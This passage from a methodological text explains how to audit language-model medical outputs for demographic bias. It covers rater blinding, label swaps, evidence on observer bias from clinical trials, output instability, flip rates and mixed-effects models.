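A longer letter can look more complete even if the extra sentences add nothing useful. The chatbot's answers in the diabetes study averaged 211 words and the specialists' 73, so length could have explained the chatbot's higher scores. Guo and colleagues added word count to their analysis and found no significant relationship with overall quality. Longer answers by specialists scored slightly lower for empathy, by about 0.24 points per 100 words.

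This makes length a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The specialists wrote few long answers, which left few answers of equal length to compare between the two sources. The chatbot's answers also had a recognisable style, and the specialists correctly identified the source in 81 percent of ratings.

Researchers should report the average letter length for each group and be careful about adjusting scores for it. If the model leaves the exercises out of letters for women, those letters are both shorter and worse, and adjusting for length would hide some of the gap. A better test is to pad some letters with empty sentences and see whether their scores rise.

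### Long sessions and small panels

Raters can become stricter, more lenient or less attentive as they work. The physicians in the Med-PaLM 2 study rated a median of 344 items each, and one rated 3,006. The median time per item was about a minute. If a physician scores all the women's letters in the morning and all the men's in the afternoon, any change in standards becomes a difference between the groups' scores. Shuffling the letters prevents this. Having each physician score a few letters twice, early and late, shows how far their standards have moved.

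Shuffling does not make two physicians representative of their profession. Abudari and colleagues recruited their experts through professional networks at four Jordanian universities. In the diabetes study, all six specialists worked for major hospital trusts in Britain, and three of them scored each answer. Such a panel can show how its own members judge the letters, but experts with another specialty, country or age might judge them differently. Recruiting more people from the same hospital would not reveal those differences.

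### Models as raters

A model can score thousands of letters without fatigue affecting the scores. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI changed the user's name and compared the chatbot's answers. They used GPT-4o to judge whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, and did the same for pairs of racial groups. Crowd workers, who were not experts, then judged a sample of the pairs of answers.

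| Groups compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o was a good substitute for these people on gender and a poor one on stereotypes about Hispanic users. Even the gender correlation may overstate the agreement, because the researchers chose 50 pairs that covered the full range of GPT-4o's ratings. Correlations tend to be higher in such a sample than among ordinary answers, most of which differ little. Models from other companies did no better overall, although the largest Llama model reached a correlation of 0.69 for the Hispanic comparison.

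The researchers also had to hide from GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group. When they included that information, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups.

The scores a model gives also depend on what it receives along with the text. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four models score treatment recommendations for 16 invented diabetes patients, once with a rubric written for each patient and once without it. The average score on each of the seven questions fell between 74 and 78 out of 100 without the rubric, and between 27 and 66 with it. The largest drop, nearly 50 points, was on whether the treatment met South Korea's insurance rules, which the models may have lacked information about.

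Recommendations from models that had received reference documents scored higher than those from models that had not, with or without the rubric, but the rubric also made the gap 1.8 to 5.1 times as large. It reversed one ranking, putting Gemma-4's recommendations below Qwen-3.5's. An audit without a rubric could therefore miss a difference that the same scoring model would detect with one.

A larger gap is not necessarily more accurate, and Baek and colleagues did not compare the scores with clinicians' judgements. Models with the rubric gave each required element 0, 1 or 2 points, while those without it gave a single score out of 100, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rubric's content from that of its format.

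Evidence on how well models match medical experts is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies with agreement rates from 66 to 96 percent and a median of 83 percent. One model agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent, so the choice of comparison can make a model look much better. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the model relied more than the medical experts did on whether an answer's wording resembled the reference answer, and it often missed errors of context. By contrast, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a jury of models matched the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases.

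*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model against physicians separately for each quality it scores, citing a study in which the best of five models matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. A bias audit also needs to check the model separately for each demographic group. Scoring every letter half a point too high leaves the gap between women and men unchanged, but scoring only men's letters too high creates a gap. Only one of the 49 studies in the review of models as raters tested for demographic bias.

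## Whether raters know the patient's group

Raters may score the same letter differently depending on whether they think the patient is a woman or a man. A physician might expect more detailed advice for women, for example, or read a letter to a poor patient more generously. Scoring error that differs by group because the rater knows or guesses the group is called differential rater error. A researcher who only compares average scores will mistake it for a difference in what the model wrote.

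### Two parts of one gap

Let S(t, l) be the average score for letters the model wrote for group t when the raters believe they are for group l. In an audit without blinding, raters see every letter with its true group, so the observed gap is S(A, A) − S(B, B). We can split this gap by adding and subtracting S(B, A), the score B's letters would get if the raters thought they were for A:

S(A, A) − S(B, B) = [S(A, A) − S(B, A)] + [S(B, A) − S(B, B)]

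The first bracket measures the part of the score gap that comes from the letters themselves, since the letters differ but the label stays the same. The second measures the part that comes from how raters treat the groups, since only the label changes. An ordinary audit gives only the sum, because nobody scores B's letters under A's label.

Generating more letters doesn't remove the bias that comes from raters knowing the patient's group. Suppose the true difference in the text is 0.10 points, and the raters' knowledge adds another 0.20. Going from 20 letters per group to 2,000 would cut the standard error from 0.16 to 0.016, but the estimate would settle near 0.30, and its confidence interval would exclude the 0.10 that the researcher wants to measure.

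Adding raters reduces bias in the average score only if the raters are biased in different directions. If one physician favours women by 0.2 points and another favours men by the same amount, the two biases cancel out. Adding more physicians won't remove a bias that most of them share, and a shared bias won't lower the agreement between them.

Calculating the gap separately for each rater can reveal some rater bias. If one physician finds a gap of 0.10 and the other finds 0.50 in the same letters, one or both may be favoring a group, or they may value different things in a letter. If both find 0.30, either the letters differ by that much or the physicians share a bias.

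### Swapping the labels

A researcher can separate the two parts by copying each letter, putting the other group's label on the copy, and having raters score both versions. The results in the table are invented.

| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for A | 4.50 | 4.30 | 0.20 |
| Written for B | 4.40 | 4.20 | 0.20 |
| Effect of the text | 0.10 | 0.10 | |

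In an ordinary unblinded audit, the researcher would see only the 4.50 and the 4.20 and report a gap of 0.30. The other two scores show that A's letters score only 0.10 higher than B's when both carry the same label. The remaining 0.20 comes from the raters, who score any letter 0.20 higher when they think it is for A.

This split assumes that the label changes the score by the same amount whichever group the letter was written for. The invented numbers fit that assumption exactly, but real ones rarely will. If B's letters had scored 4.30 when labelled A, the effect of the text would be 0.20 under A's label and 0.10 under B's, and the effect of the label would be 0.20 for A's letters and 0.10 for B's. The two averages, 0.15 each, still add up to the total gap of 0.30, as they always do, but they don't show that the text matters more under A's label than under B's. Researchers should therefore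 report all four scores.

The effects may not add together because some letters don't suit the other group. A letter that mentions bone loss after menopause looks like a mistake when the patient is labelled as a man, and a physician would mark it down. If a mismatched label lowers the scores of both groups' letters equally, the penalty cancels out of the averages. If it lowers only the women's letters, the women's lead on text shrinks by half the penalty, and raters seem to favour patients labelled as women by the same amount. Leaving such letters out isn't a good solution, because they may be the ones in which the model treated women and men most differently.

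No physician should read the same letter twice under different labels, because they would probably recognise it. With two physicians, the first can read half of each group's letters with their true labels and half with swapped labels, while the second reads each letter with the opposite label. Every letter then has a score under each label, and a stricter physician affects the scores under both labels equally.

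This design measures the effect of the label more precisely than the effect of the text, because it compares each letter with itself under different labels. Suppose the letters' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, each rating adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the analysis adjusts for each physician's strictness. With 20 letters per group, the standard error is about 0.07 for the label and 0.14 for the text. A researcher can therefore often detect favouritism by the raters with too few letters to estimate the model's bias precisely.

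The main drawback is that the researcher has to mislead the raters about some of the patients and explain this afterwards. The design also doubles the number of ratings.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used the same design to study how people judge AI models. They had 162 people work with one of six models after reading a description of that model, of a stronger one or of a weaker one. Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average if they had read about a stronger model, and 4.79 if they had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the work people produced with the model. The study shows that a label can keep affecting people's judgements after they have seen what they are judging. But the participants were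 not experts and gave an overall impression instead of scoring texts, so we can't infer from it how far a label would move a physician's score.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because many clinical trials depend on someone judging whether a wound has healed or how well a patient can move. Some trials use two kinds of assessor for the same patients, those who know which treatment each patient received and those who don't. A consistent difference between their results probably comes from that knowledge.

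Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure from the blinded and the unblinded assessments, then divided the unblinded figure by the blinded one. A result below 1 means the treatment looked better to assessors who knew who had received it. The pooled result was 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find one of 0.51.

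The unblinded assessors recorded 18 percent fewer failures than the blinded assessors among patients in the control groups and 35 percent fewer among patients who received the experimental treatment. This uneven leniency damaged the comparison much more than equal leniency would have.

A small share of wrong judgements was enough to produce this bias. In the 12 trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78 percent of patients. Across the trials, reclassifying a median of 3 percent of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates. The agreement rate alone would not have revealed the bias.

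The same researchers' second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), is closer to an audit with expert scores because the assessors used rating scales. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors found benefits 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did (0.06 to 0.40), which exaggerated the average treatment effect by 68 percent. This happened even though the scales were reliable, with a median weighted kappa of 0.64 or a median intraclass correlation of 0.82 where the researchers could find validation studies.

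A bias of 0.23 standard deviations in the nursing audit's safety scores would be about 0.11 points, which is more than the gap between urban and rural patients and about a third of the gap between women and men. This comparison is rough, because nurses reading care plans may react to a patient's sex or residence much more or much less than trial assessors react to a treatment.

### A larger study that found no average effect

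The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), challenges the idea that unblinded assessors usually bias a result. It compared blinded with unblinded trials within published reviews that included both. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the comparison covered 397 trials, and the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95 percent credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). More subjective outcomes did not show more exaggeration either. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who led the two earlier reviews, was the senior author, and the team called the result surprising.

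The two methods had given different results before MetaBLIND. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, pooled four studies that compared different trials and also got a ratio of 1.01. They contrasted this with three reviews that compared assessors within the same trials, all of which found exaggerated effects. The third looked at the time until an event and found a ratio of 0.73.

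Later reviews mostly support an effect, but they differ on its size. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled both kinds of comparison for outcomes with two categories. The table shows its results beside the others. Figures below 1 again mean that unblinded assessors made the treatment look better.

| Review | Comparison | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
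|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Assessors within the same trial | 21 | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors within the same trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (2024), Wang, Parpia and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.69 for subjective outcomes and rated the certainty of that evidence as high. Pitre and colleagues rated their within-trial estimate as moderately certain and their estimate from different trials as less certain.

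Comparing assessors within a trial is the stronger method because the patients, treatments and procedures are the same. Trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in many ways. In MetaBLIND, their odds of having properly concealed the order of treatment assignment were three times as high. Moustgaard and colleagues expected such differences to exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding, but they also explain how they could hide a real effect. Unblinded trials may more often take place under everyday conditions, where treatments work less well, and this could offset the assessors' optimism. The MetaBLIND interval also includes exaggeration of up to 14 percent, so it doesn't rule out the smaller estimate by Pitre and colleagues.

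Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may not be typical. Knowing the group can clearly shift expert judgement in some settings, but we can't predict from these trials how large the shift will be in a new setting. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

The direction of the bias is even harder to predict in a demographic audit. Many trial assessors presumably hope that a new treatment works, which pushes their judgements in the same direction. Physicians reading discharge letters share no such hope. Some may expect less of a letter to a poor patient, while others may look harder for faults in it because they know poor patients often get worse care.

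The 2021 review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical technique reliably removes this kind of bias from the scores afterwards. Including each rater in a regression corrects for one physician being stricter than another, but not for all of them being stricter with one group. An audit has an advantage over a trial because the letters still exist when it is over, so researchers can remove the labels and ask new raters to score them.

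### Raters who saw the patient's group

Raters in some studies of language models have known the patient's group. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to write short speeches in which a physician tells a patient the diagnosis. The 156 prompts varied the patient's age, sex, education, illness and geographical group. Four members of the research team scored a sample of GPT-4o's speeches for empathy from 1 to 3. They read each speech together with its prompt, which described the patient as, for example, an African or European woman.

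The team members scored speeches addressed to African women lower on affective empathy (sharing in the patient's feelings) than speeches addressed to European women (p = 0.029). GPT-4o and Claude also scored the speeches with the prompts in view, and neither model's scores differed significantly between the two groups. The evidence for a gap is limited, since the 40 human scores for each group came from only ten speeches.

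Yao and colleagues allow for two explanations. GPT-4o may be biased against African women, perhaps because its training data contained too little about them. Alternatively, both the model and the human raters may favour African women and treat them as entitled to more empathy. Such a rater could give a low score to a speech they would have found warm enough for someone else. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the scores, because nobody rated a speech to an African woman while believing it was for a European woman.

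Swapping the labels would have been fairly easy. The speeches address the patient as "you", so many may contain no word that reveals the patient's sex or origin. The raters needed to know the diagnosis and perhaps the patient's age to judge the tone, but the researchers could have given them these without the rest of the prompt.

Using members of the research team as raters creates a separate problem, because people who know that a study is about bias may look for it or take care not to show any themselves. Blinding raters to the patient's group prevents much of this, since they can't favour a group they can't identify. If they have to know the group, the researcher can at least recruit outside raters and describe the task as a quality check.

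### Blinding to the model is not enough

Many researchers call their raters blinded when they have hidden only which AI system wrote each answer. Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, compared treatment advice from ChatGPT-5 Thinking and two specialised medical systems. They removed citations and web addresses and standardised the formatting so that seven breast cancer specialists could not tell the systems apart by these features. The 20 patient profiles still stated details such as age and menopausal status.

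Hiding the system's name but not the patient's age is reasonable when comparing systems. All three systems advised the same 20 patients, so a specialist who scored advice to older patients more generously would have done so for all three. But a demographic audit compares patients, so the same specialist would create a gap in scores between older and younger patients, however well the researchers hid the system's name.

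The same limitation applies to the rubric for nursing care plans. Abudari and colleagues hid from raters which of eight models had written each plan, but their eight scenarios described the patients' demographics, and they do not report hiding these. This was not a flaw in their study, which compared models, but it would be one in a study that used the same procedure to compare plans for women and men. Pfohl and colleagues go further in their counterfactual rubric and show raters how the patients differ.

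Researchers therefore need to report what they hid from raters and how. In the nursing audit of GPT-4, the main text does not make clear whether the nurses knew the patients' groups. Trials of psychological treatments have a milder form of the same problem. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) covers 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by assessors or clinicians. Researchers reported blinded assessors in all 18, but in five they did not explain how they kept the assessors blinded.

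### Removing the group from the text

Even when the vignette is hidden, raters can learn the patient's group from the letter. A discharge letter may begin "Dear Ms Carter", call the patient "she", or include advice that women of her age should have a bone scan. Redaction means removing or replacing the words that identify the group before raters see the text.

Names, titles and pronouns are the easiest cues to hide from raters. A script can change "she" and "he" to "the patient" in every letter, and a person who isn't scoring can check the result. Replacing words works better than blacking them out, because the gaps can reveal the group. If a model mentions race to Black patients but not to White ones, for example, black bars would appear only in the Black patients' letters, and raters would soon work out what they meant.

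*With a Grain of SALT* (Arif, Khan and colleagues, 2024) asked small Llama and Gemma models for career advice, CVs and solutions to everyday problems for people of different sexes, religions and races. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, removed explicit mentions of these traits from the outputs, then judged which of two outputs was better. People checked 90 of the redacted outputs and found three that were only partly anonymised.

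Three failures in 90 is a rate of 3.3 percent, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 9 percent. That hardly matters for the scores. If a share *q* of the letters reveals the group and the effects add, the observed gap is roughly

gap in the text + *q* × effect of the label

If the label effect is 0.20 points, as in the example, explicit identifiers in 9 percent of the letters would add less than 0.02 points to the measured difference. If raters could tell the group in some other way from half the letters, that would add 0.10 points, as much as the real difference in the text.

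Arif and colleagues checked for explicit identifiers, so their check doesn't show how often a reader could have inferred the group from the remaining text. Career advice that suggests joining a network for women in engineering reveals the recipient's gender almost as clearly as a pronoun. Trial researchers face the same difficulty. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment.

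The content that reveals a patient's group may also be the difference the researcher is looking for. If the model suggests a bone scan only to women, a physician who reads this suggestion may guess that the patient is a woman. Deleting it would keep the physician blinded but erase a real difference between the letters. Researchers should therefore redact labels and keep the advice, even though this makes perfect blinding impossible.

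A model that redacts by rewriting may also change the quality of the text. It could drop a useful sentence about dealing with discrimination from the advice for a Black applicant and leave a White applicant's untouched. If it shortened one group's texts more than another's, it might also have helped that group to win. Arif and colleagues found that the shorter of two outputs won 55 to 77 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and task, which they took as evidence that short outputs were not at a disadvantage. Comparing each output with its redacted version would reveal such changes.

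### Asking raters to guess

The simplest way to check whether blinding worked is to ask the raters. In *Study Protocol* (2026), the plan for a trial of a capsule for slipped discs, assessors will guess which treatment each patient received, and the researchers will test whether the share of correct guesses differs from the 50 percent expected by chance.

In the discharge letter audit, a physician with no idea of the patients' sex would guess about 20 of the 40 letters correctly. A score of 27 or more would be statistically significant, but the test is weak with so few letters. If the physician recognises the patient's sex in eight letters and guesses the other 32 at random, the expected score is 24, and the test would detect this only about one time in five. The researcher should therefore report the number of correct guesses with a confidence interval and not rely on the significance test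 alone.

Physicians can guess a patient's group correctly even if the redaction worked. A physician who expects models to write worse letters for women may guess "woman" whenever a letter is poor. If the model does write worse letters for women, these guesses will tend to be right even when nothing in the text identifies the patient as a woman. Asking physicians what prompted each guess helps to show whether they找 found a clue in the text, such as the bone scan, or guessed from the letter's quality, for example because it seemed careless.

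Physicians should be asked to guess the patients' sex only after they have scored all the letters, because a physician who has to guess after the first letter will look for clues in the other 39. It also helps to allow "don't know" as an answer and to ask how confident the physician is, because one confident identification is more worrying than several hesitant guesses.

Before scoring begins, researchers can also ask people who aren't scoring the letters to guess each patient's group. If they guess correctly for most patients, the researchers can still improve the redaction or swap the labels instead.

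### When the rater needs to know

A serious objection to blinding is that an expert may need to know the patient's age or sex to tell whether advice is safe. A painkiller that suits a healthy 30-year-old can be risky for an 80-year-old, and some drugs are dangerous in pregnancy. In breast cancer, the right hormone treatment can depend on whether the patient has gone through menopause. Specialists who didn't know the patient's menopausal status could not properly judge the advice that Freudenberg and colleagues asked them to score.

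Blinding raters can hide a problem. If a model recommends the same dose for two patients who differ only in age, a physician who doesn't know their ages will give both letters the same score. The audit will show no gap, even though the dose could harm one of the patients.

The objection also affects how we interpret a label swap. If a physician lowers a letter's safety score on learning that the patient is 80, that may be sound judgement rather than prejudice. A label's effect is an error only to the extent that the facts of the case don't justify it, and the swap can't show how much of the effect is justified. To determine that, a second group of experts would have to decide in advance which details should change the score and in what direction.

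Income, education and place of residence rarely affect whether a drug dose is safe, though they may affect whether a patient can follow the advice. A researcher can hide these traits from raters while leaving age and any relevant medical facts visible. In the nursing audit, telling the nurses only the patients' age and sex would have protected three of the five comparisons from rater bias, but not the comparisons by age and sex.

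Researchers can also give raters the same neutral case with every letter, such as "a 58-year-old patient has broken a wrist in a fall". Raters then score all the letters against one standard, and the researcher doesn't have to mislead anyone. This works well when good advice would be the same for both groups, but raters can't tell whether the model was right to tailor a letter to the patient. They might mark down a sensible remark about menopause because the case doesn't mention it.

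The researcher can make the fixed case more specific by telling the raters that every letter is for a woman. In the invented example, with A standing for women, this would compare the two scores in the first column and give the correct gap of 0.10. But the scores would measure how well each letter would serve a woman, so a letter the model wrote for a man might score badly even if it would serve him well. If the researcher also has every letter rated with the label of a man, the design becomes a full label swap.

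Swapping labels is the only one of these methods that measures how raters treat the groups, so it is most useful when raters have to know the trait or can easily guess it. The researcher needs to swap only some of the labels, for example on 40 letters. If the label effect is close to zero with a narrow confidence interval, the remaining letters can be scored with their true labels. If the effect is large, the researcher shouldn't trust an unblinded comparison.

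The physicians could also score the discharge letters in two stages. They would first score completeness and clarity without knowing the patient's sex, and submit those scores. The researcher would then reveal the sex and ask only whether the advice is safe for that patient. Knowing the patient's sex could still bias the safety scores, but not the other two.

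## Telling a group difference from random variation

Suppose the hospital's model recommends a second X-ray for the woman with the broken wrist but not for the man. The patient's sex may have caused the difference. But the model's output is partly random, so it might also have given two different answers about the same woman. An auditor needs to know how often answers about the same patient differ before drawing conclusions from a difference between groups.

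### How often the answer changes on its own

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this rate, which they call the instability floor. They ran each of 16 invented clinical cases ten times through a model that the interface identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, changing nothing between runs. In every run, the model made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The researchers then compared each decision across every pair of runs of the same case. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7 percent.

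The floor varied widely between decisions. It was 2.2 percent for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled substances. The researchers had given the model no criteria for advising caution, so some of that instability may come from a vague question. Most of the disagreement was about a few decisions, and all ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

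The overall floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models, and neither size nor developer explained the differences. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors. An auditor therefore can't use a floor measured on another model. A floor measured on a handful of cases may also be inaccurate, since an earlier test with four cases gave 13.6 percent instead of 8.7.

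In a small pilot, researchers changed the patient from a White man with private insurance to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 6 of 24 decisions changed. When they repeated the White man's description word for word, 5 of 24 changed. They later found that one of the prompts for the original patient was worded differently, so they draw no conclusion from either count. Without the repeated prompt, however, the 6 changes would have looked like evidence of bias.

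Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time, removes much of the instability. It eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. Disagreement remained in 2.7 percent of comparisons for the fourth model and 2.3 percent for a model hosted by an outside company. But if the hospital will use a higher temperature, an audit at zero tests a different system. For example, a model that recommends an X-ray for 51 percent of women and 49 percent of men in otherwise identical cases at the higher temperature could recommend one for every woman and no men at zero.

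Taking the majority answer from five runs has the same drawback, because the hospital will probably ask the model only once. It also lowered the first model's floor by only 39 percent.

### Why a flip rate hides real effects

Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when only the demographic cue changes. For a yes-or-no answer, subtracting the instability floor from the flip rate badly understates the effect of the cue.

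Suppose the model recommends an X-ray for the woman with probability *p* and for the man with probability *q*. If we ask once about each, the answers differ when only the woman gets an X-ray or only the man does:

flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

Two answers about the same woman differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is her instability floor. The man's is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of the two floors is *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which equals (*p* − *q*)². Therefore:

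flip rate = average of the two floors + (*p* − *q*)²

The flip rate exceeds the average of the two floors by the square of the difference between *p* and *q*, so it equals the floor when sex makes no difference. Suppose the woman's chance of getting an X-ray is *p* = 0.5 and the man's is *q* = 0.6. The floors are then 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49, and the flip rate is 0.50. A difference of ten percentage points between the man and the woman therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor.

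Measuring the floor for only one group can hide the effect. In this example, the woman's floor is 0.50, the same as the flip rate. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.7, the flip rate would be 0.46, which is below the first patient's floor of 0.48. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the floor for both groups. They also warn that a flip rate no higher than the floor is uninformative and is not evidence of fairness.

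A better method is to record the direction of each change. If the probability of an X-ray is 0.6 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, we would expect only the man to get one in 30 of every 100 cases and only the woman in 20. The flip rate adds these numbers, while subtracting them gives the true difference of 10. McNemar's test for paired data checks whether the split between the two directions is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. If sex has no effect, both directions are equally likely however often answers flip at random, so the test works without an estimate of that floor.

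In this example, McNemar's test would need about 390 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting the one-point rise in the flip rate with the same probability would take nearly 20,000 cases, even if the auditor knew the floor exactly.

Real audits may need fewer cases because most decisions are more stable than this. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits using the instability they had measured, and added a ten-point effect to every case. The signed test detected the effect in 15 percent of simulated audits with 50 cases, 44 percent with 100 and 94 percent with 300. The test almost always missed effects that favoured one group in half the cases and the other group in the rest, reporting a difference in only 5 percent of simulated audits with 300 cases. An auditor who suspects opposing effects has to ask the model about each patient many times and compare the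 answers case by case.

### Comparing the cue with a paraphrase

Repeating a prompt unchanged shows how much answers vary by chance. But changing "woman" to "man" also changes the text, and models can respond to almost any change in wording. Yang and colleagues tested this with 100 medical cases and two Llama models. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain or added colourful language, and asked three questions about each case. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more than chance would explain. By the researchers' test, the answers in 12 of those 14 changed no more than they did after a paraphrase of similar size.

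A paraphrase used as a baseline has to change about as much text as the demographic edit does. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as paraphrases changed more of the words, so comparing a one-word swap with a complete rewrite would make the swap look harmless. Paraphrasing can also overstate random variation, because a reworded case may differ slightly in meaning.

Comparing two flip rates still doesn't show whether the answers shifted consistently in one direction. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers only 0.8 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, but a consistent shift could produce a difference that small. On a yes-or-no question, a nine-point increase in the probability of "yes" in every case would raise the flip rate by only about that much.

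In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender altered the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did. The researchers then measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer and in which direction the gender change moved it. Making a biography female consistently shifted the model towards "nurse", but only by about 0.5 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. A clearly detectable effect can therefore still be too small to matter much.

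### Why 100 letters are not 100 cases

Expert scores don't have this weakness, because the difference between two averages keeps its direction. The difficulty with scores is working out how many independent observations there are. If the letters for women score lower than those for men, the gap may partly reflect chance in any of four places:

- the generation, because the model happened to write some poor letters for women
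- the vignette, because a broken wrist may produce a larger gap than pneumonia
- the name, because something about one particular name may lower the scores
- the rater, because another physician might find a smaller gap in the same letters

Generating 100 letters from one prompt about a broken wrist reduces only the uncertainty caused by random variation between responses to that prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, warns against treating repeated answers to one prompt like answers from different people. Doing so exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan their sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the number of responses.

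In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised studies of language that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to check how often tests that ignore one source of variation find effects that aren't there. In extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate, which means at least 50 percent for a test designed to have a rate of 5 percent. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) found that psychologists still rarely accounted for the choice of words or pictures, despite repeated warnings.

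*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the example of people judging photographs of Black and White faces. Researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for other people and other faces, so the analysis has to allow for variation in both. In an audit, the physicians correspond to the people, and the vignettes and names correspond to the faces.

### A term for every source of variation

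The usual solution is to extend the regression with a random effect for name to vignettes and raters as well. This is a mixed-effects model, because it combines random effects with a fixed effect, the average gap. For the discharge letters, one version is:

*S* = *μ* + Δ*g* + *V* + *Dg* + *N* + *R* + *Bg* + *L* + *e*

Here *S* is one physician's score for one letter, and *g* is ½ if the letter is for a woman and −½ if it is for a man.

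| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *μ* | the average score |
| Δ | the average gap between women and men |
| *V* | how well letters for this vignette score, whatever the patient's sex |
| *D* | how far the gap in this vignette differs from Δ |
| *N* | the effect of this particular name |
| *R* | how generous this physician is with all letters |
| *B* | how far this physician's gap differs from Δ |
| *L* | how good this particular letter happens to be |
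| *e* | the remaining error in this score |

If every vignette appears equally often for both sexes and every physician scores every letter, *V* and *R* cancel out when we compare the groups. With names spread evenly over the vignettes, the variance of the estimated gap is:

σ²(*D*)/*v* + 2σ²(*N*)/*m* + σ²(*B*)/*r* + 2σ²(*L*)/*n* + 2σ²(*e*)/(*nr*)

where *v* is the number of vignettes, *m* the number of names per group, *r* the number of physicians and *n* the number of letters per group. Adding letters shrinks only the last two parts. To shrink the first part, the auditor needs more vignettes.

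The table shows what this means for an audit that uses labels instead of names. It uses invented standard deviations of 0.2 points for *D*, 0.1 for *B*, 0.4 for *L* and 0.3 for *e*.

| Vignettes | Letters per group | Physicians | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 0.10 |

Writing ten times as many letters about the same wrist vignette barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 100 letters over ten vignettes halves it. An analysis that counted every letter as a separate case would report a standard error of 0.06 for the original 100 letters on the wrist vignette and 0.02 for ten times as many. With the larger set, a gap of 0.1 points would look like five standard errors when it is about half of one.

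With only one vignette, no regression can estimate how much the gap varies between vignettes. The auditor can measure the gap for that vignette precisely, but can't say how well it would generalize to other patients. The nursing audit had one vignette and two nurses, so its confidence intervals reflect variation between care plans. They would probably be much wider if they also allowed for other cases and other nurses.

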